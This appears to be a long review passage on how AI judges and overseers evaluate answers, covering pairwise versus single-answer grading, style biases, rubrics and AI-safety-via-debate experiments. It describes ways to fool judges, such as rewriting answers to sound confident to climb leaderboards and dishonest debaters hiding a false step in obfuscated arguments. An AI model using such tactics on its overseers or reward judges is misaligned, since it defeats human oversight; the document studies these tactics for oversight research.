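Tripathi and colleagues tested whether AI judges give style more weight when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time. The judges were four open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The answers came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects such as writing, reasoning and mathematics. Each judge first judged a pair of answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more wordy or more flattering. It was told to keep every fact and figure, including the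 wrong ones. The judge then assessed the pair again, and the result counted as a flip if the rewritten answer now won. In the pointwise version, the judge scored each answer by itself from 1 to 7.

About 35 per cent of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with about 9 per cent of pointwise verdicts. The pairwise rate was no lower for the larger Llama model, at 38 per cent with 70 billion parameters and 33 per cent with 3 billion.

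These flips are not necessarily errors, because MT-Bench has no answer key for most of its questions and the experiment measured only whether the verdict changed. Confident, wordy and flattering rewrites flipped oddly similar shares of pairwise verdicts (35.5, 35.2 and 34.9 per cent). If each judge had particular weaknesses, the effects of three such different styles should have varied more. Perhaps part of the 35 per cent comes from having a strong model rewrite the answer at all, since some of the originals came from weak models such as LLaMA-13B. A neutral rewrite by o3-mini would separate the effect of style from the effect of rewriting.

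A second dataset gives firmer evidence, because a program could check the answers. It has 400 questions, each with three formatting instructions, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to assess only whether an answer followed those instructions, so a tie was the correct verdict when both answers followed all three. In these cases, the judges gave both answers the same score 85 to 93 per cent of the time when scoring them one at a time, but declared a tie only 2 to 7 per cent of the time when comparing them, though the prompt allowed ties.

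Tripathi and colleagues also ran a version that helps to rule out the possibility that the pointwise judges tied often because they were just insensitive to differences between answers. Such insensitivity would also have kept them from being swayed. One answer followed every instruction, while the other broke one, two or three. With plain wording, the two larger judges usually ranked the compliant answer higher in both formats. When the non-compliant answer sounded confident, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially where the answer had broken only one or two instructions, but pointwise accuracy hardly changed. The pointwise judges could evidently detect the violations even when the tone was confident.

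Formatting favours judging answers one at a time, though, because a judge can count paragraphs without seeing another answer. It couldn't find an omission like the one in the drug-trial summary that way. The experiment shows that comparison can distract a judge from a flaw it can find alone, but has less bearing on flaws the judge would miss without a comparison.

Tripathi and colleagues also showed how a developer could exploit the distraction. They took the three models that a Llama judge ranked lowest on MT-Bench and had another model make their answers more assertive. The three climbed considerably on a leaderboard built from pairwise verdicts, although their answers were no better, and the shifts were smaller on a leaderboard built from pointwise scores.

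### Ordinary pairs and adversarial pairs

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found earlier that the better format depends on the answers. The paper used two sets of answer pairs with human verdicts. One was MT-Bench, with 1,131 judgements of ordinary model answers. The other was the adversarial part of LLMBar, with 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table gives the percentage of the GPT judges' verdicts that matched the human ones.

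| Judge | MT-Bench, one at a time | MT-Bench, together | LLMBar, one at a time | LLMBar, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 61 | 52 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 67 | 78 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 69 | 88 | 86 |

Comparing answers was more accurate than judging them one at a time on ordinary pairs, but less accurate on adversarial ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy of 36 per cent is well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Noise alone can't push accuracy below chance, but the noise model predicts this result when style outweighs quality in the judgments.

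Both halves of the result should be discounted somewhat. On MT-Bench, the judges that scored answers one at a time gave whole-number scores, so they often tied two answers that a human had ranked. On another set of ordinary pairs, Jeong and colleagues used a finer score, averaging the numbers on the scale weighted by the probability the judge gave each. There GPT-4o scored 94 per cent when it compared answers and 90 per cent when it judged them one at a time, so much of the 17-point gap on MT-Bench may come from the whole-number scores. On LLMBar, the advantage of judging answers one at a time shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 points, or six pairs out of 319, for GPT-4o.

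To see how the comparisons went wrong, Jeong and colleagues asked a judge, apparently GPT-3.5, to write out the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose but gave the flaw too little weight. Two of the paper's authors did the reading, with no outside check, but the result fits Tripathi and colleagues' formatting experiment, where judges that could see a violation stopped penalising it once the tone was confident.

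A remedy called PrePair has the judge analyse each answer in isolation, then read both analyses and choose between the answers. In one case, the instruction was to generate an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer listed several, including self-driving cars, voice assistants and fraud detection, while the other described a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The ordinary pairwise judge preferred the list because it was broader. With PrePair, the judge noted that the instruction was for only one example and chose the vacuum cleaner.

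On LLMBar, PrePair raised the scores of two weaker judges, GPT-3.5 from 36 to 54 per cent and GPT-4o mini from 68 to 78. A control with the same layout, but with both answers in view during each analysis, left them at 38 and 69 per cent, so the benefit came from analysing each answer separately and not from the extra writing. GPT-4o had little room to improve: PrePair corrected only one more pair than plain comparison did, and the control did just as well. On MT-Bench, PrePair lowered the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini by about three points each.

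### Newer judges

The trend in the table suggests that current judges may no longer have this problem, and there is some evidence of that for length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how much length influenced 21 judges comparing MT-Bench answers. The bias was below 0.011 for every judge, an order of magnitude smaller than the effects found in studies of models from 2023. The paper warns that this result comes from one set of instructions and one way of measuring length.

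*Judging the Judges* (2026) is a reason to take the warning seriously. When filler was added to one answer in a pair, Llama and two other judges still favoured the padded version, with a bias of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). All of them rightly preferred the longer answer when the short one had lost real content. A developer therefore has to test a particular judge to know whether it has a length bias, and in which direction. Both papers measured bias only in comparisons, so neither shows whether judging answers one at a time would have reduced it.

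Language is another surface feature, and it shows more clearly how each format affects a bias. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, multiple-choice questions with one correct and one incorrect option, one in English and the other in a different language. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English option whether or not it was correct.

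Grading answers one at a time doesn't remove this kind of bias. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' scores for single answers shift substantially with the answer's language. But the shift applies to good and bad answers alike. A Llama 3 judge scored the better of two chat answers at least as high as the worse one 88 per cent of the time in English, 86 per cent in Russian and 85 per cent in Italian. So in a comparison, a bias towards a surface feature cancels out when both answers have the feature, but can decide the result when only one does. An overseer could therefore match answers for language, length and tone before comparing them, which takes some work but keeps the benefit of the contrast.

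### Coarse scores can hide a bias

The main objection to Tripathi and colleagues' result is that pointwise grading may conceal a bias instead of removing it. Suppose a confident tone lifts a judge's impression of an answer from 5.8 to 6.2. On a scale of whole numbers, both round to 6 and the judge reports a tie, but a direct comparison would still reveal the preference. Tripathi and colleagues describe a score weighted by probabilities, which should rarely produce exact ties. Yet 85 to 93 per cent of cases were ties, which suggests that the judges nearly always put almost all the probability on one whole number.

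The clearest evidence for the objection comes from judges of synthetic and recorded speech. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) changed one acoustic property of a clip at a time and tested judges both on pairs of clips and on single clips. All five judges that could compare clips preferred a version made six decibels louder, although the added volume had no bearing on how well the speaker or speech system had performed. Their average preference was 0.58, where 0.5 means indifference. SQ-LLM preferred the louder version at a rate of 0.59 but gave both versions identical scores on its five-point scale. When comparing clips, UniSRM almost always rejected the one with a second of silence added at each end (a preference of 0.07), although about 86 per cent of its separate scores were the same for the padded and unpadded clips.

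For these two judges, the pointwise scores would have given a false impression of fairness. But the explanation fits Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most recent model in the study, less well. It had the strongest preference for loudness in comparisons, at 0.62, but when it scored clips separately, it gave the louder ones 0.19 points less on a ten-point scale, a difference too small to be reliable. Rounding hides a small bias completely only if the judge gives the same number every time. If the scores vary from clip to clip, a steady bias should push some of them up to the next number and raise the average over 150 or so clips. Gemini's average didn't rise, so either the bias in its separate scores was too small to distinguish from noise, or hearing the two clips together created most of the bias.

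Comparison doesn't always reveal more, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clips with added silence about half a point higher when it judged them alone, but showed no preference between padded and unpadded clips when it compared them. Huo and colleagues conclude that comparison helps expose small acoustic differences, but that the same sensitivity can give an irrelevant difference more influence over the verdict. Written explanations offered little protection against this, since UniSRM's never used the words "loud" or "volume", even where loudness had changed its verdicts. In Jeong and colleagues' study, by contrast, the judges named the flaw and then ignored it.

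A preference that appears only in comparisons may also be mostly noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times, and score each answer separately another 50 times. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still picked winners, but on average 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. In the worst case, 56 per cent did, which was possible because the judges could also declare a tie. On average, it took 11 repetitions to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the most common of the 50 verdicts.

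Yagubyan's interpretation of this is that judges who are forced to choose pick winners between answers that barely differ. That is probably right for the unstable pairs, though some of the instability may come from order effects, since the order of the answers varied between runs. But it doesn't explain why all 50 verdicts agreed on 8 of the 29 pairs for one judge and 10 for the other, which noise would almost never produce. Both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10 when scored separately, so the scores had little room to show a real difference or a steady bias. Nearly half of the variance in those scores came from the judge giving different scores to the same answer, so a single run of separate scoring couldn't have settled much either.

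Coarse scores also affect studies that find no difference between the formats. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no difference, partly because many of its judges gave every reply the same score, which turned all their verdicts into ties. When a judge did vary its scores, grading one reply at a time could be clearly better. For coherence, for example, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement score was 0.35 when it graded one reply at a time and 0.25 when it compared two.

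Individual ratings sometimes do worse than comparisons only because they fall at the wrong points on the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing papers matched human scores better than rating them did, but that the advantage disappeared once the analysis used each method's own base rate. The ratings had ordered the papers about as well as the comparisons had, and a developer can correct where ratings fall on the scale afterwards, without showing the judge two papers at once.

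How much a hidden bias matters depends on how the overseer uses the verdict. If the overseer only wants to know whether an answer passes, a bias that shifts scores by a fifth of a point is harmless except near the threshold. The same bias matters more when training uses a pairwise reward, because the model is rewarded for a win however narrow the margin.

### Distinction bias and decoys

Psychologists found similar effects in people before AI judges existed. In *Distinction Bias* (2004), Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who gets only one of them. In one study, participants imagined selling a book of their own poems. Those who considered several sales figures together predicted they would be noticeably happier selling 240 copies than 160, and 160 than 80. Among people who imagined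 just one outcome, selling some copies felt much better than selling none, but the exact number made little difference.

An overseer may compare several answers, but the person who asked the question usually reads only one. An overseer who prefers an answer with nine examples to one with six may be responding to a difference that no reader of either answer alone would notice. This is a good argument for judging answers one at a time when the aim is to predict how satisfied a user will be, but a weaker one when the aim is to find errors. Someone who reads a summary of a drug trial that omits a side effect won't notice the omission either, but may still be harmed by it.

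In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described a different problem, now known as the attraction effect or decoy effect. They asked students to choose among products such as beers, cars and restaurants. Suppose one beer is cheap and ordinary, another is expensive and good, and a third costs even more than the good one without being any better. Huber and colleagues found that adding an option like the third beer tended to increase the share of people who chose the option that clearly beat it, here the good beer, even though the addition gave them no reason to change their minds. The preference between two options therefore depended on a third that hardly anyone wanted.

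AI judges are also sensitive to which other answers they see. Tripathi and colleagues asked two Llama 3 models to rank three answers, then replaced one and checked whether the order of the remaining two had reversed. The order reversed in 7 to 17 per cent of cases, and more often when the replaced answer came first in the list. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) had judges choose the best of two or three answers, and varied whether the third came from a sibling of one of the other two models or from an equally strong model from another company. The source of the third answer made a small but consistent difference to the judges' choices. Both studies show that the set of answers matters, but not that the attraction effect is the cause, because neither used true decoys, which are built to be worse than one answer but not the other.

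When an overseer scores each answer on its own, the score can't depend on a rival answer in this way, unless the overseer is a person whose scores drift towards the score they gave the previous answer.

### Judging against a standard

An overseer who doesn't compare answers needs something else to judge them by, and the usual choice is a rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested how well a rubric works on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Six versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions and then graded every answer, one at a time, against the official marking scheme.

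Differences between answers explained 95.6 per cent of the variation in scores, while differences between judges explained 0.2 per cent. More expensive judges gave much the same scores as cheaper ones. Longer answers didn't seem to score higher. Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's, but their average score was 0.868 out of 1, compared with 0.875 for Luna's. Lin also found no sign that judges favoured answers from their own model family.

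This is weaker support for isolation than it looks, because the marking scheme for 16 of the 24 questions gave the judges the official answer. Lin tested what that answer contributed by regrading the answers to 12 of the questions with parts of the scheme removed. Without the detailed criteria, reliability was 0.89, compared with 0.88 under the full scheme (1 would mean that the judges are interchangeable). Without the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.63 and the marks rose. The judges still separated good answers from bad on a mathematics question that they could solve themselves, but on questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread of marks shrank to about a third of its previous size.

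Much of the reliability of isolated grading in this study therefore came from a trusted second answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a reference answer also raised pointwise accuracy on adversarial pairs, from 65 to 72 per cent for 11 open models and from 84 to 87 per cent for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The judge only checks the new answer against the reference, so it has no reason to compare how appealing the two are.

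Lin's study didn't compare answers in pairs, so it can't show that comparison would have brought length bias back. It also had no human markers, and the essays got nearly the same mark whatever guidance the judges had. Either the models write equally good essays or the judges can't tell them apart. Essay questions are also the least likely to have an official answer, and most of the open-ended work that overseers will need to check is unlikely to have one either.

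### Training on pairs and judging alone

A possible compromise is to train the judge on comparisons but have it judge answers one at a time in use. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* does this with pairs of answers that differ as little as possible except in the quality being judged. It starts with an answer labelled as meeting or failing a criterion, such as containing no invented facts. One model writes a second answer to the same question that should get the opposite label but keeps the same style, length and topic. Another model checks the pair in both orders, and the pair enters the training data only if both checks confirm the intended labels.

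The method trains a judge on pairs of answers that match in tone and length and differ only on the criterion. In an ordinary pair, the better answer may also be longer or more confident, and a judge can learn to rely on these distractions. The judge is Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and it also trains on the original single answers.

Training the judge on pairs of answers as well as single answers raised its average macro-F1 across six criteria from 87.9 to 90.4. The largest gain was in detecting hallucination, from 94.9 to 99.6. For safety leakage, the gain was within the normal variation between runs. Training on pairs alone reached 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5, so learning which of two answers is better did not by itself teach the judge to decide whether a single answer meets a criterion.

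The paper also compares joint training with merging, in which a developer trains one model on single answers and another on pairs, then averages their parameters. For one parameter, let θ₁ and θ₂ be the best values for single answers and for pairs, and let h₁ and h₂ measure how quickly each kind of error grows as the parameter moves away from its best value. If a share w of the training data is single answers, joint training settles at

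θ = (w·h₁·θ₁ + (1 − w)·h₂·θ₂) / (w·h₁ + (1 − w)·h₂).

If the pairs carry no information about a parameter, h₂ is 0 and the parameter stays at θ₁, the best value for the task the judge will do. Merging would still move it towards θ₂. In the experiment, merging scored 86.6 at best, lower than training on single answers alone.

Some of the 2.5-point gain may come from the extra labelled answers rather than from pairing them. The test answers also came from the same datasets as the training answers, and nobody had rewritten the bad ones to sound confident. The training pairs should make the judge harder to distract, but testing that would require running the finished judge on rewritten answers like those Tripathi and colleagues used.

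## Why the other answer may need an advocate

People who want overseers to compare answers and people who want them to grade one at a time both accept whatever second answer is available. This is usually another sample from the same model, so it may repeat the first answer's mistake. Supporters of debate would instead give someone an incentive to find the contrast that most undermines the first answer and explain it to the overseer.

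### An opponent who gains by finding the flaw

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for two AI agents and a human judge. Each agent sees a question and states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, agents that learn by playing against each other should end up telling the truth, because an agent that lies would lose to one that refutes the lie.

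"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday and judges the answers. Alice answers Alaska, and the judge can't tell whether there is a better choice. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it. So far this is an ordinary pairwise comparison, except that Bob had a reason to pick the destination most likely to beat Alaska. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge had forgotten about the passport and switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. The debate ends when one agent believes nothing it could add would change the judge's mind.

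Alice can't switch to Hawaii after Bob answers Alaska with Bali, because Bali only had to be better than Alaska. Alice therefore has to open with the best destination available, or Bob will name a better one and win. The debate also stays short, because each agent does better by pursuing the one point it expects to be decisive than by listing every beach, price and temperature.

A second example shows how little the judge may need to check. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks for the count in each half, and Alice says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Bob disputes the second figure, so Alice divides that half into 6 from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and Bob disputes the 5. After at most seven divisions, Alice has to claim that a particular number is prime when it isn't. If the number is 91, the judge can refute her by dividing it by 7. The judge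 only has to check that Alice's figures add up and test one number. A count up to a million would take about 20 divisions.

Irving and colleagues put this in terms of computational complexity. A judge with limited time who checks an answer directly can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If the judge instead watches a debate with perfect play and enough rounds, the judge can handle any problem in PSPACE. This class is thought to be much larger, and it contains every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. They present this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and trained models don't play perfectly. They also worry that Alice might open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and that the judge would then dismiss a sound argument against it.

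In the 2018 debate game, neither agent has to lie. Both may give the same answer, and neither is rewarded for deception itself. Most later experiments instead gave one debater a wrong answer to defend, which makes honesty easier to test but changes what the results mean.

### What each protocol adds

To find out why debate helps, researchers compare it with simpler arrangements.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | What it adds |
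|---|---|---|
| Answer only | An answer with no case for it | – |
| Consultancy | One AI's case for an answer that the experimenter assigned | A one-sided argument |
| Open consultancy | One AI's case for the answer it prefers | The AI's own view of which answer is right |
| Double consultancy | Two cases for two answers, each written without sight of the other | An advocate for the second answer |
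| Debate | Two opposing cases, with replies | Refutation |

In the multiple-choice experiments, the judge sees two possible answers even in consultancy, but only one has an advocate. Comparing consultancy with debate therefore tests fairly directly whether a contrast answer works better when someone argues for it.

Consultancy with assigned answers is easy to beat. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues designed it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound truthful whether or not it is. Their consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusts it completely is right half the time. A real assistant usually defends what it takes to be the right answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used nine sets of questions and also let the consultant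 choose which answer to defend. Its choice was correct for 88 per cent of questions about a supplied text, 84 per cent of questions without one, and 71 per cent of questions involving images. A judge who always agreed with this consultant would score the same percentages without any skill.

A judge who always believed the AI would catch none of its errors. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found something close to this in open consultancy, where judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. In open debate, where a second AI had to oppose the first one's choice, judges did slightly worse than in consultancy when the first AI was right but much better when it was wrong.

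### Debates about stories the judge can't read

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long stories. Only the debaters could read the story, which simulated the gap between an expert AI and a less knowledgeable overseer. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried one-turn and two-turn debates between people, and neither made human judges significantly more accurate.

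Michael and colleagues got a better result a year later with longer debates, in which the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Many of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. When GPT-4 argued in place of the humans, the two protocols did equally well. In 46 per cent of the judges' mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, so an advocate for the right answer helps only if it argues well.

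*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found a clear advantage for debate when the debaters were AIs. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. AI judges were right 76, 54 and 48 per cent of the time, respectively. The AI judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

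Both debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not. Khan and colleagues gave AI judges quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. The debaters' arguments therefore helped the wrong side on balance, and much of debate's value came from showing the judge parts of the hidden story. Extra rounds didn't help either, although they should have given the honest debater more chances to expose a lie.

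*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) examines the parts of the advantage separately. An AI judge answered QuALITY questions after reading arguments from small models trained to persuade it.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, scored separately and then combined | 72% |
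| A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing from both sides, even separately, accounts for four points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate. Reading the two cases together adds three more. Both gains fit the noise model. The last two points are harder to interpret because the debaters were trained for debate and the consultants for consultancy. Refutation probably explains little of this remainder, since one-turn debates, where neither side could reply, were as accurate as two-turn debates.

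None of this shows that an opposing case helps a judge who can already see everything. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this on questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was often a weaker model. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with a single consultant who was assigned an answer to defend. But compared with answering unaided, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate, gave Gemini Pro 1.0 no reliable gain, and made Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as strong as the debaters, less accurate. Even on questions about a text, judges did better reading the text themselves than following a debate about it.

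So most of the gain in the story experiments probably came from hidden evidence. That benefit is realistic, since an overseer checking a summary of 500 documents can't read them all and would be helped by the right quotation. But the letters problem has no hidden text. The overseer has every fact needed to reject 128 and fails to put them together.

### A critic for code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the most informative test of that situation. A strong model, the proposer, writes an answer and argues for it. The same model, in the role of critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. Neither role requires the strong model to defend a position it considers false. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

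The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, whose solutions could be checked against hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Wrong answers endorsed, as a share of all answers | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking |
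|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

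Each arrow runs from consultancy to debate. In the first row, about 26 per cent of the proposer's answers were wrong, which implies that the share of wrong answers the judge rejected rose from roughly 39 to 67 per cent. It rejected about as many correct answers as before. If the verdicts serve as a training reward, catching more wrong answers is the most important improvement, because rewarding wrong answers trains the model to produce more of them.

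In one programming problem, the critic helped the judge find an error it had missed when working without a debate. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are attached directly to the root, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below n. When the judge saw the program alone, it retraced the examples in the problem, added one trivial case and approved. In the debate, the critic raised the lower bound. The judge rederived it and built a test that neither debater had run, with n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so no such tree exists, but the program accepts the input.

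The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on a problem where the program printed 4 for an input of 0 and the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to that input, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0, which the program did not contain. The judge endorsed the program with 99 per cent confidence.

### When the critic helped

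Elasky and colleagues think two conditions separate the pairs of models that gained from those that didn't. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees the answer alone, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as something to check. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was at most barely better than the judge, and the judge checked less on its own when a critic was present.

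Five pairs are too few to establish this, and both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the main comparison can't show which one matters. The rates of checking come from another AI model that read samples of the transcripts, and no human checked its labels. The first condition has some separate support from a rerun of the 122B pair, in which replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model cut the gain from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The gain shrank because the new judge was much better at spotting errors unaided, while the score in debate hardly changed.

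The judge's instructions also affected the result. The original ones told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. With simpler instructions, the 35B judge did better in consultancy and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate for this pair. With both the stronger judge and the simpler instructions, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. A critic is therefore most useful to a weak overseer, which is the case debate's supporters care about, but the 14-point figure overstates the benefit.

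The fall in wrong endorsements also depends on the choice of baseline. On the puzzles, the proposer's defence made the Opus judge more trusting than when it saw the answer alone. It rejected far fewer correct answers (2.5 per cent of all answers instead of 21.0) but endorsed more wrong ones (27.7 per cent instead of 16.0). Debate reduced wrong endorsements to 18.5 per cent, which is still no better than with the answer alone. For this judge, the critic mostly reversed the rise in wrong endorsements that one-sided advocacy had caused, while preserving the drop in rejections of correct answers. The Gemini judge and the larger Qwen pair's judge did endorse fewer wrong answers in debate than when they saw the answer alone.

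Almost all of the critic's effect came from its opening statement. In the three pairs that gained, verdicts after the opening matched verdicts after the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. This result and the one-turn results from Arnesen and colleagues fit poorly with the original theory, in which the judge needs the replies because a first objection can be as misleading as a first answer. The replies may have added little because these critics rarely objected without cause. They rejected a correct answer in about 1 to 2 per cent of puzzles, so a rebuttal had few false objections to correct. On code they did so in 3 to 11 per cent of cases, often because they had traced the program wrongly.

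The judges that gained also ended up within three points of the critic's score, so an overseer who trusted the critic could have adopted its verdicts and done about as well. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic might not deserve that trust. But these critics were trying to be accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about a critic that deliberately lets flaws pass.

Elasky and Nakasako had earlier tried debate on a different set of programming tasks, where the judge's false-positive rate was 90 per cent with debate and 30 per cent when it saw the answer alone. They blamed this result on faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. They had AI models review all 1,140 tasks and found at least one problem in 57 per cent of them. That makes their explanation plausible, and it suggests that the answer keys in other oversight studies may also contain errors.

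### An objection or a rival answer

The critic never writes an answer of its own, so these gains are evidence for showing the overseer objections rather than contrast answers. Elasky and colleagues came closer to testing contrast answers in a smaller experiment on code. It used double consultancy, in which two consultants each wrote and defended an answer without seeing the other's, and the judge ruled on both. For the larger pair of Qwen models, macro-F1 was 0.717 with two consultants and 0.695 with one, a difference that could easily be chance. For the smaller pair, it was 0.638 with two consultants and 0.694 with one, a statistically significant drop.

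This seems to contradict Arnesen and colleagues, whose judge gained seven points when it read a second case. The results probably differ because the judge of the story questions knew that exactly one of the two answers was right, so any weakness in one case counted in favour of the other. In the programming problems, both programs could be right or both wrong. A strong case for the second program was therefore little evidence about the first, and the judge had to assess two long, confident arguments instead of one. In practice, overseers usually can't assume that exactly one answer is right.

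The double-consultancy experiment covers only two pairs of models and one kind of task, and its two answers came from the same model, which may often have made the same mistake twice. The judge also had to find any difference between the programs, which a critic does in advance. From the objection that 128 "assumes letter 9 arrives before any afternoon typing", the judge gets the useful part of the contrast with 704 without having to read the rest of the second solution.

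Contrast answers might still help the critic. When critics wrongly agreed with an answer, they had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem in at least 85 per cent of the cases reviewed. On a puzzle, for example, they would adopt the proposer's rule and check only that the proposer had applied it correctly. Someone who solves the problem before seeing the proposer's answer can't take the framing from it, though they may arrive at the same one independently. An obvious design would have the critic write its own solution first and then explain where it differs from the proposer's. Elasky and colleagues didn't test this, and neither of their protocols is a close substitute.

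### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

All of this assumes that a capable opponent can point to the flaw. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can prevent that, a tactic debate researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. The debater breaks an easy question into many difficult steps, at least one of which is false. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which step fails. If one step in 100 is false, neither side knows which, and the rules require the opponent to name it, a guess succeeds one time in a hundred. Barnes saw this happen in actual debates, though no one had planned it.

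The 2018 theory avoided the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the bad step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses far more, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a large software change, this would mean documenting how and why every line works.

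*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that examine only part of an argument, but changes the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one a person can judge. Bob only needs to give probabilities that Alice can't show to be wrong, so he doesn't have to offer a rival answer or locate the flaw in her argument.

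In the 100-step example, Bob doesn't know which step is false, but he can say that each step is 99 per cent likely to be true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she can't reliably pick a step where that estimate is bad. Yet the hundred doubts of 1 per cent add up to 100 per cent, which is enough to allow for certainty that at least one step is false. Alice's argument therefore fails, because it needs every step to hold.

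The theorem shows that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation, even if the prover obfuscates. It also shows that an honest prover can win against any dishonest estimator if a "stable" argument is available. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. The 100-step argument is unstable because lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99 per cent can take the conclusion from certain to false. A programmer who supplies many overlapping tests has a more stable case, because the other tests still support it if one is in doubt.

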